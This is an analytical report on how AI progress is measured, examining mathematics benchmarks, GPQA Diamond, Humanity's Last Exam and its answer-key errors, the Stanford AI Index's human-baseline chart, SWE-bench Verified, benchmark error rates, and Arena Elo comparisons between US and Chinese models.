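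None of the scores described above changed. Those on MATH, AIME and the Olympiad were already at or near the maximum, and the Riemann hypothesis is not a FrontierMath problem. If Epoch AI had added it as number 339, solving it would have raised a model's score by 0.3 percentage points, the same as solving an undergraduate problem in Tier 1. The scores also did not reflect an OpenAI model's disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture in May 2026 or the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture that Alpöge found with Claude in July.

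Progress on the Riemann hypothesis can be measured by a single number, θ. The hypothesis concerns the zeros of the zeta function, which govern how evenly the prime numbers are spread. Mathematicians have a good formula for the number of primes below x. If no zero has a real part above θ, the formula is off by at most roughly x^θ. Until 2026 nobody could prove any value of θ below 1. In early October OpenAI published a proof for θ = 7/8. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) discusses this result among others. Six weeks after OpenAI's proof, Alpöge's proof lowered θ to 1/2, the lowest value possible. For the roughly 5 × 10^77 primes below 10^80, this reduced the proven limit on the formula's error from about 10^70 to about 10^40.

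Most attempts to chart progress on open problems count solutions, because few of the problems have a number that can be tracked. In August 2026 researchers at METR examined five well-known lists of problems for *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026). On the mathematician Ben Green's list of 100, they found 13 dated solutions from 2019 to 2025, just under two a year. The last dated solution on David Hilbert's list of 1900 was from 1998. Across the five lists, AI had helped solve three problems in 2026, one of them only in part, which METR considered weak evidence that progress had sped up. The lists also overlap. The Riemann hypothesis is on three of them, so Alpöge's proof would count three times.

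The hundreds of problems posed by Paul Erdős give a longer series, but the dates are unreliable. METR's chart shows more solutions in 2026, many of them credited to AI, and an earlier rise in 2024 that METR could not explain. The website that tracks these problems changed 111 of them from "open" to "solved" between January 2024 and August 2025, according to Quanta Magazine (2026). Some had been solved years before, and their status changed only because someone had found or checked the old proof.

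A simple count also treats all problems as equal. VibeMathed, a public catalogue of problems solved with AI, had 14 entries for 2025 and 510 by early August 2026. It rates each problem from 0 to 100 by how much mathematicians cared about it before it was solved, with the Riemann hypothesis at 100 and a typical Erdős problem at 10. These ratings may put problems in a sensible order, but adding them up would make ten typical Erdős problems worth as much as the Riemann hypothesis.

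Announced solutions also leave out the failures, and Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, call them "a numerator without a denominator". A few projects report both numbers. Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, tried 353 open Erdős problems and solved nine, or 2.5%, at a few hundred dollars per problem. OpenAI tried its model on about 4,000 open problems and published papers on 372 of them, or 9%, in October 2026. According to Leech and colleagues, OpenAI considered 63% of the 372 fully solved (6% of those tried). Only 42% of the 372 came with a complete proof in Lean (4% of those tried).

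Epoch AI's *FrontierMath: Open Problems* provides a lasting list of problems against which AI solutions can be counted. At the end of July 2026 it had 50 unsolved problems, sorted by importance. A computer program can check a proposed solution to each. The number counted as solved by AI depends on how credit is assigned. Epoch AI originally listed a problem as solved by AI only if the AI had worked alone, and otherwise credited people. In September 2026 it added a "human + AI" label for cases where people had directed the AI but would probably have failed without it, and relabeled several problems.

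Adamczewski and Bloom's own benchmark has 68 Erdős problems that were open in August 2026, chosen for their interest and difficulty. Each model gets $300 of computation per problem and no human help, and only a proof in Lean earns credit. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems (3%), and four other models solved none. In September the same model solved the last FrontierMath Tier 4 problem that no AI had solved, according to the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026). That put it near the top of the Tier 4 scale, despite its low score on the Erdős problems. The Erdős benchmark will be hard to reuse, because once someone publishes a proof, later models can learn it from their training data.

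## Scientific reasoning: GPQA Diamond and Humanity's Last Exam

Computers can often check answers and proofs in mathematics, but they can check few answers in biology, physics or chemistry. Tests of scientific reasoning therefore rely on experts to write the questions and confirm the answers. The two best-known tests are GPQA, from 2023, and Humanity's Last Exam, from 2025. AI scores on both have risen greatly, but it is much less clear what experts would score and how many of the official answers are wrong.

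### How experts built GPQA

A team led by David Rein at New York University built GPQA, short for "Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A". It has 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, each with four options. People who had a doctorate or were studying for one wrote questions in their own field. Another expert in the field tried each question and suggested improvements, the writer revised it, and a further expert tried the new version. Finally, three skilled people from other fields tried it, with free use of the web, and spent more than half an hour on a typical question. If they still failed, a clever person could not simply look up the answer, which is why the name includes "Google-Proof".

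According to LabIndex, a catalogue of AI benchmarks, the experts scored 65%, or 74% after discounting clear mistakes that they recognized afterward. The non-experts scored 34% even with the web. The best AI system at the time, based on GPT-4, scored 39%, according to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026), which reviews how AI compares with experts.

If someone knows the answers to a share k of the questions and guesses the rest, the expected score is k + (1 − k)/4, so

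k = (score − 25%) / 75%

On this simple assumption, the experts could answer 53% of the questions without guessing, GPT-4 19% and the non-experts 12%. GPT-4 was therefore further behind the experts than their raw scores of 39% and 65% suggest.

Most charts use GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions that both experts answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong. Epoch AI describes it as a higher-quality subset, which is more accurate than calling it the hardest part of GPQA, as some leaderboards do. It is the hardest part only for non-experts. The experts scored 81% on it, higher than on the full set.

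### From 39% to 96%

The table gives the main steps on the frontier curve. The first three Diamond scores are from CodeSOTA's *GPQA*, and the figure for o3 is from Stanford HAI. OpenAI reported the next two scores itself, and they are listed in There's AI For That's *GPQA Diamond*. The last is from an Epoch AI test listed in LLM Reference's *GPQA*.

| Date | Model | Score | Wrong answers out of 198 |
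| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| November 2023 | GPT-4 | 39% (full set) | – |
| May 2024 | GPT-4o | 53.6% | 92 |
| June 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 59.4% | 80 |
| September 2024 | o1-preview | 78% | 44 |
| December 2024 | o3 | 87.7% | 24 |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 93.2% | 13 |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 94.4% | 11 |
| October 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon | 96.4% | 7 |

Nearly all of the rise happened in 13 months. The largest single step, 19 points, came with o1-preview, an early version of OpenAI's reasoning model o1. Scores rose only 9 points over the next 22 months, though that gain eliminated about 70% of the remaining errors.

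At this level the test no longer separates the leading models. Six models from December 2025 to April 2026 scored between 93.2% and 94.4%, a range of about two questions. Scores for the same model can vary almost as much between testers. Google reported 94.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, while *GPQA Diamond* by Vals AI, a company that tests models, gives 95.45%, two questions more. Vals AI considers the benchmark saturated, so it has stopped running new models on it.

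### What "PhD level" means on this test

AI companies and journalists often describe scores on GPQA as "PhD level". At least four published figures could set that level.

| Expert score | Questions | Whose answers | First model above it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 65% | Full set | GPQA's own experts | o1-preview, September 2024 |
| 69.7% | Diamond | Experts recruited by OpenAI | o1-preview, September 2024 |
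| 74% | Full set | GPQA's own experts, discounting mistakes they recognized | o1-preview, September 2024 |
| 81.2% | Diamond | GPQA's own experts | o3, December 2024 |

When OpenAI launched o1-preview, it recruited people with doctorates to answer the Diamond questions, and they scored 69.7%. Some leaderboards still use that number, including Inside Job's *GPQA Diamond* (2026). Stanford HAI instead uses 81.2% as the human baseline, both in its GPQA Diamond chart and in its summary chart, which scales many tests to human performance. In September 2024, o1-preview was 8 points above one group of experts on Diamond and 3 points below another.

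The disagreement lasted only three months, because o3 beat every figure in the table. OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024 but didn't release it until the following April, so a chart that goes by release dates puts the last crossing in 2025. Models were improving so quickly that a 16-point difference between baselines hardly changed the date. That difference matters more for the size of AI's lead today, which is 31 points over the lowest baseline and 15 over the highest. The lowest baseline is also a poor comparison, because it comes from the full GPQA set and the model's score comes from Diamond.

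The 81.2% has a different problem, because the same experts' answers helped decide which questions went into Diamond. Suppose a test has 200 questions, and a typical expert has an 80% chance of answering each of the first 100 correctly and a 50% chance on each of the rest, for an average of 65%. Two experts take the test, and the organizers keep only the questions that both got right. On average, that leaves 64 of the easier questions and 25 of the harder ones. A new expert would score about 72% on these 89 questions, up from 65%, because the selection favored easier ones. The original two would score 100%, even if luck had helped them on some questions.

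Diamond's selection rule must have been looser than this, or its experts would have scored 100% too. Rein and colleagues probably kept a question if an expert who got it wrong accepted the official answer after seeing the explanation. Even so, the 81.2% partly reflects the experts' luck, so it overestimates what other experts would score. OpenAI's recruits had no part in choosing the questions, so their 69.7% is free of this bias. But OpenAI published few details about who the recruits were or how long they had, and it had an interest in a low human score because it was launching a new model.

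Each of these figures combines the scores of specialists tested in their own fields, with chemists answering the chemistry questions and physicists the physics questions. A model answers all of the questions, so one that scores above 81.2% has outscored a panel of specialists, which is a stronger result than "PhD level" implies.

### Humanity's Last Exam

As scores on GPQA neared the maximum, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and the company Scale AI built a harder and broader test. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes its 2,500 questions across mathematics, the sciences, engineering and the humanities. Academics around the world wrote them, partly for a share of $500,000 in prizes. Most questions require a short answer rather than a choice from a list, so guessing seldom helps.

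Before human review, the organizers' system tested each question on several of the leading models of the time, including GPT-4o, and rejected it if they answered correctly. Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed.

The benchmark's design therefore produced low scores at launch in January 2025, when GPT-4o got about 3% and the best models scored under 10%. Models used in the filter could still score above zero because a model sometimes correctly answers a question on a second try after missing it on the first. If equally difficult questions had been chosen without looking at these models' answers, the models would have started with higher scores and had less room to improve.

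Stanford HAI reports that the best score on Humanity's Last Exam rose from under 10% to 38.3% in a year. Filtering explains little of that gain of about 30 points. GPT-4o gained only about 3 points from a second try, and even a new model with different weak spots would not gain 30 that way. *Quo Vadis?* (Jedlička, 2026), a review of AI in scientific discovery, reports that GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had passed 40% by June 2026. The *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, lists Claude Fable 5 at 55.5%, with the older Claude Opus 4.8 as a fallback.

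Jedlička places AI scores on Humanity's Last Exam from the first half of 2026 below the level of human experts. That is surely right if each question goes to a specialist in its exact topic, but nobody could answer most of the questions alone. Stanford HAI charts a human baseline for GPQA but not for Humanity's Last Exam. Measuring one would require hundreds of specialists, and most of the obvious candidates wrote questions for the test.

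### The dispute over wrong answers

Filtering against models also raises the share of questions with wrong official answers, just as it raised the share of mislabeled photographs in the harder versions of ImageNet. If 3% of the 70,000 attempts had wrong official answers and all of those passed the filter, they would make up 2,100 of the 13,000 questions that passed, or 16%.

Human reviewers were supposed to catch such errors. But they spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check its accuracy in full, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. The article reports on a July 2025 audit by FutureHouse, a research organization that builds AI systems for scientists. FutureHouse used its own literature-searching system and human experts to check the 321 chemistry and biology questions that had no images. Published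 research contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) explains that the remaining 20% depended on interpretation.

One of the disputed questions was which noble gas was the rarest on Earth in 2002. The official answer was oganesson, an artificial element. Physicists have made only a handful of atoms of it. FutureHouse objected that oganesson lasts for a fraction of a second and is probably not a gas. The question looks like a riddle, and such riddles are a good way to stump a model that gives the textbook answer.

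Phan and colleagues responded by running their own check and adding the results to their paper. They put the error rate at 15.4% for the whole test and 18% for biology, chemistry and health. With a single reviewer per question, the figure would have been 25%, because nobody can overrule a lone reviewer who wrongly rejects an answer. That probably accounts for part of the gap between 18% and FutureHouse's 29%, though the two checks also covered somewhat different questions. Both sides had an interest in the result. FutureHouse was promoting a tool for finding errors in science, and Phan and colleagues were defending their own test, though even they accept that roughly one answer in six is open to serious doubt.

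*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a later and larger check, gives a worse picture. Outside experts and several AI models attempted all 2,500 questions, and reviewers at the Chinese company Alibaba made the final decisions. They accepted 641 questions as released, revised 1,170 and could not settle the other 689. Many of the revised questions had a fault only in the written explanation, which doesn't affect scores, but in 624 cases, 25% of the test, the question or the official answer itself needed to change.

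One of these concerned a technique for speeding up language models, in which one model drafts text and another accepts or rejects each piece. The question was how often the second model would accept the draft if the two models were identical. The official answer was "less than 1", on the grounds that chips make tiny rounding errors, so a model that reasoned correctly from the theory would have lost the point. Zhai and colleagues changed the answer to exactly 1, as the theory requires.

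The repairs raised seven models' scores on the whole test by about 8 to 12 points each, without changing their order. On the text-only questions whose wording or answer had changed, GPT-5.2 rose from 14% to 52% and Gemini 3 Pro from 19% to 49%. These new scores are close to the two models' results on the whole repaired test, so the repaired questions seem to be about as hard as the rest.

Some of this gain may be circular, because Zhai and colleagues used AI models to flag suspicious questions and suggest repairs, which could have pulled the new answers toward those that models tend to give. Human experts made the final decisions, and there is no sign that the process favored Alibaba's own model, Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which gained no more than its rivals. A bias shared by all the models would be harder to detect.

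Errors in the answer key also distort the test's measure of calibration error, the typical gap between a model's stated confidence and its accuracy. Margondai and colleagues note that this gap was more than 70 points at launch, with models claiming to be nearly certain of answers that were marked wrong. Some of that was real overconfidence, but the gap also grows when a model is confident and correct but marked wrong. On the repaired questions, GPT-5.2's calibration error fell from 63 points to 28.

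### Why the top of the scale is below 100%

Let f be the share of faulty questions on a test, and m the chance that a solver who never makes a mistake happens to match the official answer to a faulty question anyway. The highest score such a solver can expect is

1 − f(1 − m)

On Humanity's Last Exam, m is close to zero because most answers are free-form. The ceiling is about 85% with Phan and colleagues' error rate of 15.4%, and 75% if the 25% of questions that Zhai and colleagues repaired are counted as errors. Some of the 689 unsettled questions may lower it further. Claude Fable 5's score of 55.5% therefore corresponds to between 66% and 74% of the questions with sound answers, assuming it never matched a wrong one. The model may fail closer to a quarter or a third of the questions experts can answer, rather than the nearly half that its score would imply if the ceiling were 100%.

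GPQA Diamond is less flawed. Epoch AI estimates that about 8% of its questions may be invalid, according to LabIndex. Since the questions are multiple-choice, a flawless solver would match the answer key on about a quarter of the invalid ones by luck, which puts the ceiling at 94%. Gemini 4 Argon scored 96.4%, perhaps because fewer than 8% of the questions are faulty. The model may also have learned to give the answer a question writer would expect, even where it is wrong, or it may have seen some of the answers in training, since they have been online since 2023. In any of these cases, another point on GPQA Diamond would be weak evidence of greater scientific ability.

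### Answering questions and doing research

GPQA's format does much of a scientist's work in advance. The question writer has already chosen a problem that has a solution, supplied only the relevant facts, and narrowed the possible answers to four. Researchers have to choose the problem, decide what evidence would settle it, obtain that evidence, and work out whether a strange result is a discovery or a broken instrument. Phan and colleagues acknowledge that a high score on Humanity's Last Exam would show expert-level performance on closed questions, but would not by itself show that a system could do research on its own.

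Jedlička similarly notes that research seldom consists of isolated problems and usually takes many steps over a long period, from reading the literature to planning experiments and interpreting the data. The review describes systems that attempt several of these steps, such as Google's Co-Scientist and FutureHouse's Robin, in which teams of AI agents propose, criticize and refine hypotheses under human supervision.

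Most of the numbers in Jedlička's review measure how widely scientists use AI. Publications about AI in the natural sciences grew by more than a quarter between 2024 and 2025, to about 80,000. By September 2024, AI had helped write perhaps 22% of the text in computer science papers and around 9% in mathematics papers. These figures would be the same whether AI produced the ideas or corrected the grammar, so they cannot confirm that the rise from 39% to 96% on GPQA Diamond has sped up science.

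Auditing Humanity's Last Exam was closer to real scientific work than taking it. The auditors had no answer key, so they had to search the literature, weigh conflicting papers and decide whether each question had an answer. FutureHouse's AI system did a useful part of this work. Even with experts and several leading models working together, Zhai and colleagues could not reach a verdict on 28% of the questions.

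## The AI Index chart: many tests scaled to human performance

Stanford HAI's AI Index puts many benchmarks on one chart by dividing AI scores by human ones. The 2026 edition's chart runs from 2012 to 2025, with one line for each of eleven benchmarks and a horizontal line at 100% labeled "Human baseline". Six of the benchmarks are ImageNet, MMLU, MATH, AIME, GPQA Diamond and SWE-bench Verified. The other five are VQA (questions about pictures), SQuAD 2.0 (questions about short passages), SuperGLUE (a mix of language tasks), MMMU (college-level questions that combine text with diagrams and tables) and OSWorld (tasks on an ordinary computer desktop).

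According to Stanford HAI, the best AI systems match or beat people on long-running tests such as ImageNet, SuperGLUE and MMLU. They have reached or come close to the human level on GPQA Diamond, MMMU and AIME, but are still below it on OSWorld and SWE-bench Verified.

### The formula and its baselines

If s is the best score any model achieved on a test in a given year, and h is the human baseline, the chart plots

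height = 100% × s/h

On GPQA Diamond, the best score in 2025 was 93% and the human baseline was 81.2%, which gives a height of 115% on the chart. This means the best model got 15% more questions right than the experts did.

The chart does not list its human baselines. The appendix to the full report gives Stanford HAI's sources for the AI scores but not for the human ones. Several likely baselines appear elsewhere in the report or in the original papers, though Stanford HAI does not confirm that the chart uses them.

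| Test | Human score | Who took the test | Highest possible point on the chart |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNet | 94.9% | One practiced annotator | 105% |
| MATH | 90% | An Olympiad gold medalist | 111% |
| MMMU | 88.6% | The best human expert | 113% |
| GPQA Diamond | 81.2% | The test's own experts | 123% |
| OSWorld | About 72% | Computer science students | 139% |

The human baseline for MATH is inferred. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) put the best system 7.9 points ahead of people on that test. No score can exceed 100%, so the baseline was at most 92.1%, which is consistent with the gold medalist's 90%. For OSWorld, the 2026 edition reports a best score of 66.3%, within six points of human performance.

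### Why the heights are not comparable

The last column of the table follows from the formula. A perfect score is 100%, so no line can rise above 100%/h. A baseline of 95% caps a line at 105%, while a baseline of 65%, the experts' score on the full GPQA set, would cap it at 154%. Perfect scores on two tests could therefore appear 49 points apart on the chart because one test was harder for people than the other.

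For lines above 100%, the chart can make similar leads over people look very different. SENet, the last winner of the ImageNet contest, had an accuracy of 97.75%, which puts it at 103% on the chart. The best GPQA Diamond score of 2025 is at 115%, so AI's lead looks about five times as large in science as in image recognition. The two leads are nearly the same size when counted in errors. SENet made 2.25 errors per hundred photographs, while the human annotator made 5.1, or 2.3 times as many. On GPQA Diamond, the best model made 7 errors per hundred questions, while the experts made 18.8, or 2.7 times as many.

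Heights below 100% have a similar problem. Random guessing on GPQA Diamond's four-option questions scores 25%, which the formula converts to 31% of human performance. A line for a multiple-choice test therefore starts about a third of the way to human performance through guessing alone. On MATH, guessing scores close to zero because the answer could be almost any number or expression.

The choice of baseline can also determine whether a line crosses the human level. For MMMU, the 2025 edition used a human score of 82.6%, while the 2026 edition uses 88.6% and labels it the best human expert. The best model of 2025 in Stanford HAI's list, Gemini 3 Flash, scored 87.6%, which is 106% of the older baseline and 99% of the newer one. The best score in 2024 was 78.2%, or 95% of the older baseline. A reader who compared the two editions without noticing the change would see AI rise 4 points, from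 95% to 99% of human performance. Using either baseline for both years gives a rise of about 11 points.

### A scale with two fixed points

Douwe Kiela and colleagues used a different scaling in their 2021 paper on Dynabench, a platform for building benchmarks, and the website Our World in Data uses a version of it for a similar chart. It sets the first recorded AI score on a test, s₀, to −100 and the human score to 0:

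height = 100 × (s − h)/(h − s₀)

Here are the ImageNet winners from 2012 on under both methods, with AlexNet as the first score and 94.9% as the human one.

| Year | Top-5 accuracy | AI Index scaling | Kiela scaling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2012 | 83.6% | 88% | −100 |
| 2013 | 88.3% | 93% | −58 |
| 2014 | 93.3% | 98% | −14 |
| 2015 | 96.43% | 102% | +14 |
| 2017 | 97.75% | 103% | +25 |

The AI Index line looks almost flat, rising 15 points from 12 below human level to 3 above it. The other line rises 125 points. Both cross human level in 2015, because each formula puts a system above that level exactly when s is greater than h. Readers can safely compare only the crossing date between the two charts.

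Kiela's method doesn't depend on where the raw scale puts its zero, because it fixes two points, as the Celsius scale does with the freezing and boiling points of water. If the organizers had reported error rates instead of accuracy, the last column would be the same. The AI Index formula would give a different chart, since dividing the human error rate by SENet's gives 227%, not 103%. With Kiela's method, multiple-choice tests also don't start higher on the chart than other tests, because the first system is at −100 even if it was only guessing.

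The drawback is that the shape of the line now depends on the first score. If the series began with the 2010 winner's accuracy of 71.8%, SENet would be at +12 instead of +25. The scaling stretches a line most when the first AI score was already close to the human score. If the first score were 88% and the human score 90%, each further percentage point would move the line by 50. Every line also starts the same distance below human level, so the chart cannot show that early systems were much closer to human performance on some tasks than on others.

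Under either method, heights above the human line can't be compared across tests, because a perfect score can be at different heights. It would be at +45 in the table above, but at +68 on GPQA Diamond if the scale starts from GPT-4o's 53.6%.

### Which tests get a line

The 2025 edition of the chart had eight lines, and Stanford HAI said its team had picked one benchmark to represent each task. GPQA Diamond and MMMU were new to the chart that year. The 2026 edition kept all eight and added OSWorld, SWE-bench Verified and a second mathematics benchmark, AIME.

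Adding new tests keeps the chart informative, because saturated lines don't show whether systems improved in the latest year. It also creates a pattern that a reader could mistake for a general rule of AI progress, in which a line starts well below human level, climbs steeply for a few years and flattens just above 100%. The AI Index adds tests once they are well known, usually after systems have begun to do well on them.

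Both editions also report tests outside the chart on which AI is much further behind. In the 2025 edition, the best system solved 35.5% of the problems in BigCodeBench, a programming test, against a human standard of 97%, which would have put it at 37% on the chart. Stanford HAI nevertheless wrote that there were "very few task categories where human ability surpasses AI". In the 2026 edition, the clock-reading test ClockBench would be at 56% on the chart, and robots complete only 12% of real household tasks, which most adults can presumably do. If the chart included lines for these two, it would give much less of an impression that AI is overtaking people at everything. Stanford HAI does caution that the chart covers tasks "that can be structurally evaluated" and may miss much of what real-world use requires.

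Some results would not fit on the chart because they have no single human baseline. RE-Bench is a set of AI research tasks that people and AI agents work on within a time limit. With two hours, the best AI systems scored four times as high as human experts, which would be 400% on this chart. With 32 hours, people scored twice as high as AI, which would be 50%. Every human baseline assumes a time limit and a set of tools, but the chart's lines can't show these conditions.

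### Scores reported by companies

Stanford HAI takes AI scores from leaderboards, public repositories and company announcements, and assumes the companies' figures are accurate. Rerunning every test would be impractical, and outright false scores are probably rare. The larger problem is that a company can choose how to run its model for a test.

The year in which AI reached human level on MMLU depends on which prompting method counts. When Google launched Gemini Ultra in December 2023, it reported a score of 90.0%, just above the 89.8% that the test's creators had estimated for human experts. As the 2025 edition notes, Google had used a prompting method that other developers did not use. With the standard method, Google's own figure was 83.7%, which is 93% of the human baseline instead of 100%.

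Similar gaps appear within the 2026 edition. Its timeline of model releases gives Claude Sonnet 4.5 a score of at least 77.2% on SWE-bench Verified, but its chart of SWE-bench results, which includes only models run with the same simple agent program, gives 71.4%. A company's figure may fairly show what its model can do with good supporting software, but scores from a shared agent program are better for comparing models. Taking the highest available score also tends to overstate performance, because the best of many noisy scores is often partly due to luck.

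### SWE-bench Verified: 60% to "close to 100%"

Stanford HAI writes that performance on SWE-bench Verified rose "from approximately 60% in 2024 to close to 100% in 2025". These are percentages of a human baseline, not the share of the benchmark's 500 programming problems that AI solved. The same chapter gives raw scores of 76.3% for GPT-5.1 and 77.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.5 led the comparison that runs every model with the same agent, scoring 76.8%. Anthropic had reported 80.9% for that model in November 2025. The best systems therefore solved roughly 385 to 405 of the 500 problems.

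Those scores count as close to 100% only if the human baseline is around 80%, and Stanford HAI does not say where such a figure came from. The baseline could arguably be 100%, since the programmers who originally fixed these faults wrote code that passes the hidden tests. AI would then be at about 80% on the chart, substantially below the human level. But few programmers could repair unfamiliar software on a first attempt without asking questions, so a typical person's score might be far lower than 80%.

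The benchmark is a subset of SWE-bench, a set of 2,294 problems from 12 projects written in the programming language Python. In 2024 OpenAI hired 93 software developers to screen 1,699 of the problems for unclear descriptions and unfair tests, and kept 500. The company's later review still found enough faulty problems to put the practical ceiling near 84%, so faults in the test account for some of the gap between AI scores of 77% to 81% and a perfect score.

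The chart's height of 60% for 2024 is also puzzling. Each height is a raw score divided by the same human baseline, so the rise to 100% in 2025 means that the raw score grew by a factor of 1.67. If the best score in 2025 was 77% to 81%, the best score in 2024 must have been 46% to 49%. But the 2025 edition of the AI Index gives 71.7% for 2024. At that score, a height of 60% would require a human baseline of 120%, which is impossible.

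The most likely explanation is that the 71.7% belongs to OpenAI's o3, which was announced in 2024 and released in 2025. The older edition would then have dated o3 by its announcement, and the newer one by its release. AI gained between 5 and 9 points in 2025 if o3 is dated by announcement, and more than 30 if it is dated by release. Stanford HAI cites this line as evidence that improvement is "rapidly accelerating", but much of the steep rise in 2025 may come from counting o3 in that year instead of 2024.

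### "Error rates" of 2% to 42%

One of the 2026 edition's main findings is that widely used benchmarks contain invalid questions, at rates that one review found to range from 2% on a mathematics section of MMLU to 42% on GSM8K, the school arithmetic test. The GSM8K figure is hard to reconcile with Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score of 96.4% on that test in 2024, because the model would have had to match most of the wrong answers.

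The review is by Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, who developed a way to find bad questions without reading all of them. They started from the answers of 40 to 91 language models to the questions in each of nine benchmarks. Suppose that model i has ability θᵢ and question j has difficulty zⱼ, and that the logit of the model's chance of answering correctly is

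θᵢ − zⱼ

Better models should be more likely to answer each question correctly, so success on one question should go with success on the others. If strong models tend to fail a question that weak models pass, the question may be flawed. The researchers ranked the questions by how badly they broke this pattern, and experts examined the top 50 in each benchmark.

One GSM8K question concerns a $20,000 car that loses value at "a constant rate of 21% per year" for three years. The official solution subtracts 21% of the original price, or $4,200, each year, which gives $7,400. A stronger model is likely to subtract 21% of the remaining value each year, get about $9,861, and be marked wrong.

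The vertical axis of the AI Index figure is labeled "Precision@50", the share of those 50 questions that the experts confirmed to be invalid. It measures how well the method picks out bad questions. It indicates little about how common they are in the whole test, because the method picked those 50 as the most suspect.

Even when read as Precision@50, the AI Index's percentages appear to be half what they should be. Each of the 50 questions counts for 2%, so every percentage should be even, but the AI Index's figure shows 9%, 23% and 31%. In the original figure, Truong and colleagues printed the number of invalid questions beside each bar, and their highest precision was 84%, or 42 out of 50. Stanford HAI seems to have copied these counts and added percent signs. The table shows what the numbers mean if that is what happened.

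| Benchmark | Questions | Invalid among the 50 checked | Precision@50 | Minimum share of the whole test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MMLU high-school math | 271 | 2 | 4% | 0.7% |
| OpenbookQA | 500 | 2 | 4% | 0.4% |
| MMLU clinical knowledge | 252 | 6 | 12% | 2.4% |
| MMLU professional medicine | 261 | 6 | 12% | 2.3% |
| AIR-Bench | 5,693 | 9 | 18% | 0.2% |
| MedQA | 998 | 23 | 46% | 2.3% |
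| ThaiExam | 560 | 26 | 52% | 4.6% |
| MMLU, five other subjects | 565 | 31 | 62% | 5.5% |
| GSM8K | 997 | 42 | 84% | 4.2% |

The last column is only a lower limit, because nobody checked the remaining questions in the same way. The evidence is better for GSM8K. An earlier review had marked 88 of the 997 questions as invalid, and the expert working with Truong and colleagues found 16 more, bringing the total to 104, or about 10%. Stanford AI Lab's summary of the study gives a rate "as high as 5%" next to the same 88 questions, though 88 out of 997 is nearly 9%. Stanford HAI's news article about the study, *Squashing Fantastic Bugs*, gives "as many as one in twenty", which is also far below 42%.

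Counting grading faults can give a higher figure. In a separate check of the first 100 GSM8K questions, about 30 were invalid, 28 of them because of faults in the program that graded the answers. Only about two had unclear wording or a wrong official answer. In one case, the program accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00". Such faults lower scores on the leaderboard that uses the program, but better grading software would remove them without any change to the questions.

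Even a few percent of bad questions can change how models rank when their scores are near the top of the scale. After the earlier review's corrections to GSM8K, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 moved from third-to-last to second among the models compared. The AI Index is therefore right that invalid questions are a serious problem, but its figure greatly exaggerates how many there are.

### The US lead over China

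Stanford HAI also reports that the best American model led the best Chinese one by 2.7% in March 2026, and concludes that the performance gap between the two countries has "effectively closed". This percentage comes from the Arena, a public website where users enter a request, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The votes produce ratings similar to chess Elo ratings. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had 1,503 points and the Chinese model Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview had 1,464, a difference of 39 points, which is 2.7% of 1,464.

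On an Elo scale, only differences between ratings have a meaning. If model A is d points ahead of model B, the expected share of votes for A, leaving ties aside, is

P = 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400))

For d = 39, P is 56%. The formula uses only the difference between ratings, so adding 1,000 points to every model would leave all predictions unchanged but reduce the American lead from 2.7% to 1.6%. Subtracting 1,000 would raise it to 8.4%. Chess federations and the Arena set the general level of their ratings by convention, so expressing a lead as a percentage of a rating is as arbitrary as saying that 20 °C is twice as hot as 10 °C.

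The table converts several of the AI Index's percentages into votes.

| Comparison | Rating gap | AI Index percentage | Expected share of votes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best closed model over best open-weight model, May 2023 | 174 | 15.2% | 73% |
| Best closed model over best open-weight model, March 2026 | 49 | 3.4% | 57% |
| Best US model over best Chinese model, February 2025 | 5 | 0.4% | 51% |
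| Best US model over best Chinese model, March 2026 | 39 | 2.7% | 56% |

Open-weight models are ones that anyone can download. The percentages put the gaps in the right order but make them all look small. For example, a gap of 15.2% looks minor, even though the leading model wins 73% of votes and most users clearly prefer it. The gap had nearly closed in February 2025, then widened somewhat to a modest lead in March 2026.

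The earlier figure is uncertain. For February 2025, the 2025 edition gives a gap of 23 points, or 1.7%, and the 2026 edition gives 5 points. The difference may be because the newer edition uses ratings with "style control", which adjust for features such as the length and formatting of answers. The 18-point revision is almost half the gap that the 2026 edition reports for March 2026.

Votes also measure only what users ask about and can judge. If two models both write a good birthday message, the vote depends on taste and each should win about 50% of the time, even if one is much better at mathematics. Differences in ability on hard tasks therefore affect the votes less when most requests are easy. The gap between American and Chinese models could be larger or smaller on a software engineering test than on the Arena.

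### The dispute over the Arena

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argued in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the Arena's ratings favored large companies. Its operators let developers test unreleased models privately and publish only the ones they chose. According to the paper, Meta tested 27 private versions before it released Llama 4. Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the Arena's data, while 83 open-weight models together had received about 30%. Training on such data improved a model's results on Arena-style questions, so a high rating may partly reflect that training. Stanford HAI repeats this concern in its 2026 edition, along with evidence that the length, style and order of answers sway voters.

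Private testing can raise a rating by luck alone. If a company tests 27 equally good versions, and chance moves each rating by about 10 points either way, the highest rating will typically be about 20 points above that version's true level, or half of the American lead over China.

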